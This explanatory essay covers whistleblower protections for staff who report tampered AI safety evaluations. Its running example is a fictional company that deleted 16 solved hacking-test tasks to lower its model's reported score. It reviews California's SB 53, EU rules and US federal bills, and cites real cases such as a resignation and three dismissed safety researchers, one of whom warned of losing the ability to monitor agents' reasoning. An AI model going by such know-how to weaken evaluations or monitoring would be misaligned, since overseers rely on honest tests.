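The testing firm saw only 184 tasks when it confirmed the fictional company's passing result. Any employee who had seen the original file could have told the firm about the other 16.

Records can't replace staff who report tampering, because some tampering leaves valid records. Hashes and timestamps can't reveal a private trial run before the freeze, and a colleague who saw its score in a chat message may be the only person able to report it. Staff also hear reasons that nobody writes down. A log can show that an engineer deleted 16 solved tasks after the run, but only a colleague could have heard the launch manager ask for 16 tasks to be removed.

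Staff are often the first to see that a deadline is weakening a test. An OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4 Omni into a week, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Employees had objected to the schedule. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

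Employees can recognise an improper change only if they know the rules. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying of the company's safety procedures, "I could never really tell what we had promised". A company should therefore show its staff the frozen plan, the threshold and the name of whoever approves amendments, even if it keeps the tasks secret.

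### A working reporting route

A tester at the fictional company who overhears the launch manager's request should write a dated note of what she heard and saw, with the run numbers and file hashes. She should leave the tasks and transcripts on the company's systems, because copying them to a private account could endanger others and give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her. If she deposits a hash of her note with a lawyer, she can later prove that she didn't rewrite it. Whoever receives her report should immediately stop all deletion of related logs, messages and backups, including automatic deletion.

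Testers should report an altered evaluation to someone who didn't write the test and doesn't gain from the release, such as the separate reviewer. If they are accusing the chief executive, they should go straight to directors who don't work at the company. They also need a way to reach those directors if the reviewer doesn't answer.

An anonymous web form hides her name, but if only three people heard the remark, the manager will soon guess who reported it. She could instead report that the model had solved all 16 deleted tasks and that nobody had rechecked the other 148, which anyone with access to the logs might have noticed. The investigator could then ask for the records of several amendments at once, so that the request doesn't point to her. But she would have to leave out the remark, which is her best evidence of intent. A mailbox that lets the investigator send her questions without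 learning her name would let her decide later whether to disclose the remark.

The company should acknowledge a report within days and answer it before deciding on release. If the answer takes three months, as it reasonably might for a complaint about expenses, the company may already have released the model. An investigator can check in an afternoon whether someone audited the other 148 tasks. The company should tell the tester what the investigator checked and whether the score changed, and the tester should be able to appeal to the board.

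### What California's SB 53 protects

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employers about violations of the law, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the duties a developer could violate, including publishing a framework, posting a report before releasing a new model and sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

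The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include testers but may exclude salespeople and contractors. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger or violation, but doesn't have to be right.

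Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but welcomes its secure channel, its protection of internal reports and its requirement that employers post workers' rights.

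SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### When an altered test breaks no published promise

SB 53 doesn't specifically forbid changing an internal test. Whether it would protect a tester who reports such a change depends on what else the company promised or published, and on what risks it took.

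| What the fictional company did | Would SB 53 protect a report to the attorney general? |
|---|---|
| Deleted the tasks after promising in its framework to apply the frozen test | Yes, because the company broke its own framework |
| Made no such promise, but published the 19.6% score as evidence of safety without mentioning the deletions | Probably, because the statement may be materially misleading |
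| Made no such promise and published nothing about the test | Only if the tester has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |

SB 53 leaves a gap in the last case. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A score of 26% on a hacking test wouldn't by itself establish such a risk. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it wouldn't fill this gap because they must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

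A company can itself narrow the gap in protection by promising in its framework to freeze its tests and publish every amendment. Secretly deleting tasks would then be a violation of the framework that staff could report.

### Protection in the European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the directive, employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months of acknowledging it. Workers may also go directly to a public authority. People who go public are protected only in certain circumstances, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

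The directive may cover an altered test even if the company broke no published promise. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and a test without the questions that expose a model's failures arguably doesn't qualify. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it. But each member state applies the directive through its own employment law, so a tester in San Francisco probably couldn't use it to challenge her dismissal.

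### Federal bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that existing laws often don't help because they usually protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that AI staff worry about aren't illegal yet.

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly fix this. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. That might cover the tester even if the company published nothing.

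In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Another proposal could displace California's rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks and accept independent review. The wider package it came from would block state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of a lawmaker who helped write the package said it would bring California's frontier safety law, SB 53, under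 federal control. The final text would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower protections survived.

### Passing on confidential material lawfully

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU directive treats a disclosure as lawful if the reporter meets its conditions and had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. None of these rules allows an employee to post test files online. The tester should see a lawyer before she takes any document out of the company.

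An employee who reports an altered evaluation can usually do so without revealing confidential details. For example, she can tell a regulator that "the model solved all 16 tasks that the engineer deleted" without describing any of the tasks, and the regulator can then ask the company for the files.

Contracts can still discourage people who have the right to speak. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted reports to regulators. OpenAI replied to a letter from Senator Grassley that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff, and that its policy protects employees' right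 to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald.

### David Robinson's resignation

Some employees report a problem by resigning. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, left after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He complained that the company's culture was unsuited to systems that can act in the world by themselves, but he didn't allege that anyone had altered a test.

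He made two proposals, which thezvi quotes. The first was that AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. He couldn't recall a single OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The second was that researchers need new science to ensure much more capable systems choose safely when nobody is watching, before companies build them.

In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gives the example of an airport mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards keep that mistake from causing a disaster, and Robinson wants governments to expect the same redundancy from AI companies.

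OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi also agrees with it but thinks borrowed safety practices won't be enough for systems more capable than people.

Aviation also has a reporting scheme that AI companies could copy. American pilots and mechanics can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar scheme would suit an engineer who, three days before a launch, rechecked only the solved tasks and later realised that doing so was unfair.

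Robinson could speak more freely after resigning, but he lost his access and influence inside the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's pace made this next to impossible.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute concerns how the three handled information and dealt with outside groups. Neither side has alleged that anyone altered a test.

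Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced by Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's inbox. In a post quoted by Financial Express, she wrote that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that IT hadn't removed it when she asked. She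 said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote a joint letter in which they denied leaking to the press and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so repeatedly, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.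 They praised the researchers' contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. They also said that the company generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange was unlikely to resolve anything. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep its promise on outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside researchers. The following month, it announced its first four agreements with assessors.

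The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company hasn't said whether it told the researchers what the breach was. SB 53 might not help the researchers much. It doesn't protect talking to METR, though it might protect warnings to their own managers if they had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic danger.

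### Guarding secrets without silencing staff

An AI company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. Staff who work with outside evaluators may know about unreleased models and unfixed security flaws, and a well-intentioned leak can still do harm. If reporting a concern protected someone from every later dismissal, a careless employee could file a report just to keep their job.

Colleagues who don't know why someone lost their job may avoid doing anything that person did. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Suppose five people know about an altered test and each has a 40% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, that figure falls to 41%. In practice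 it could be even lower, because one dismissal can frighten all five, and their decisions would then not be independent.

Clear written rules would protect both staff who report and the company's confidential information. The fictional company could let staff tell an approved evaluator which runs exist, how many tasks each completed and who approved an amendment, but require permission to share weights, task solutions or unfixed flaws. It would then judge a breach by what the employee disclosed, and frequent contact with evaluators would not count as a breach in itself.

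The company should also give a dismissed employee the specific reasons in writing. It may have good legal and privacy grounds for not publishing them, but secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them from someone who already knows the confidential information. If the employee had recently reported a safety concern, directors outside management should review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. The company can protect its secrets by suspending the person's access while the directors decide.
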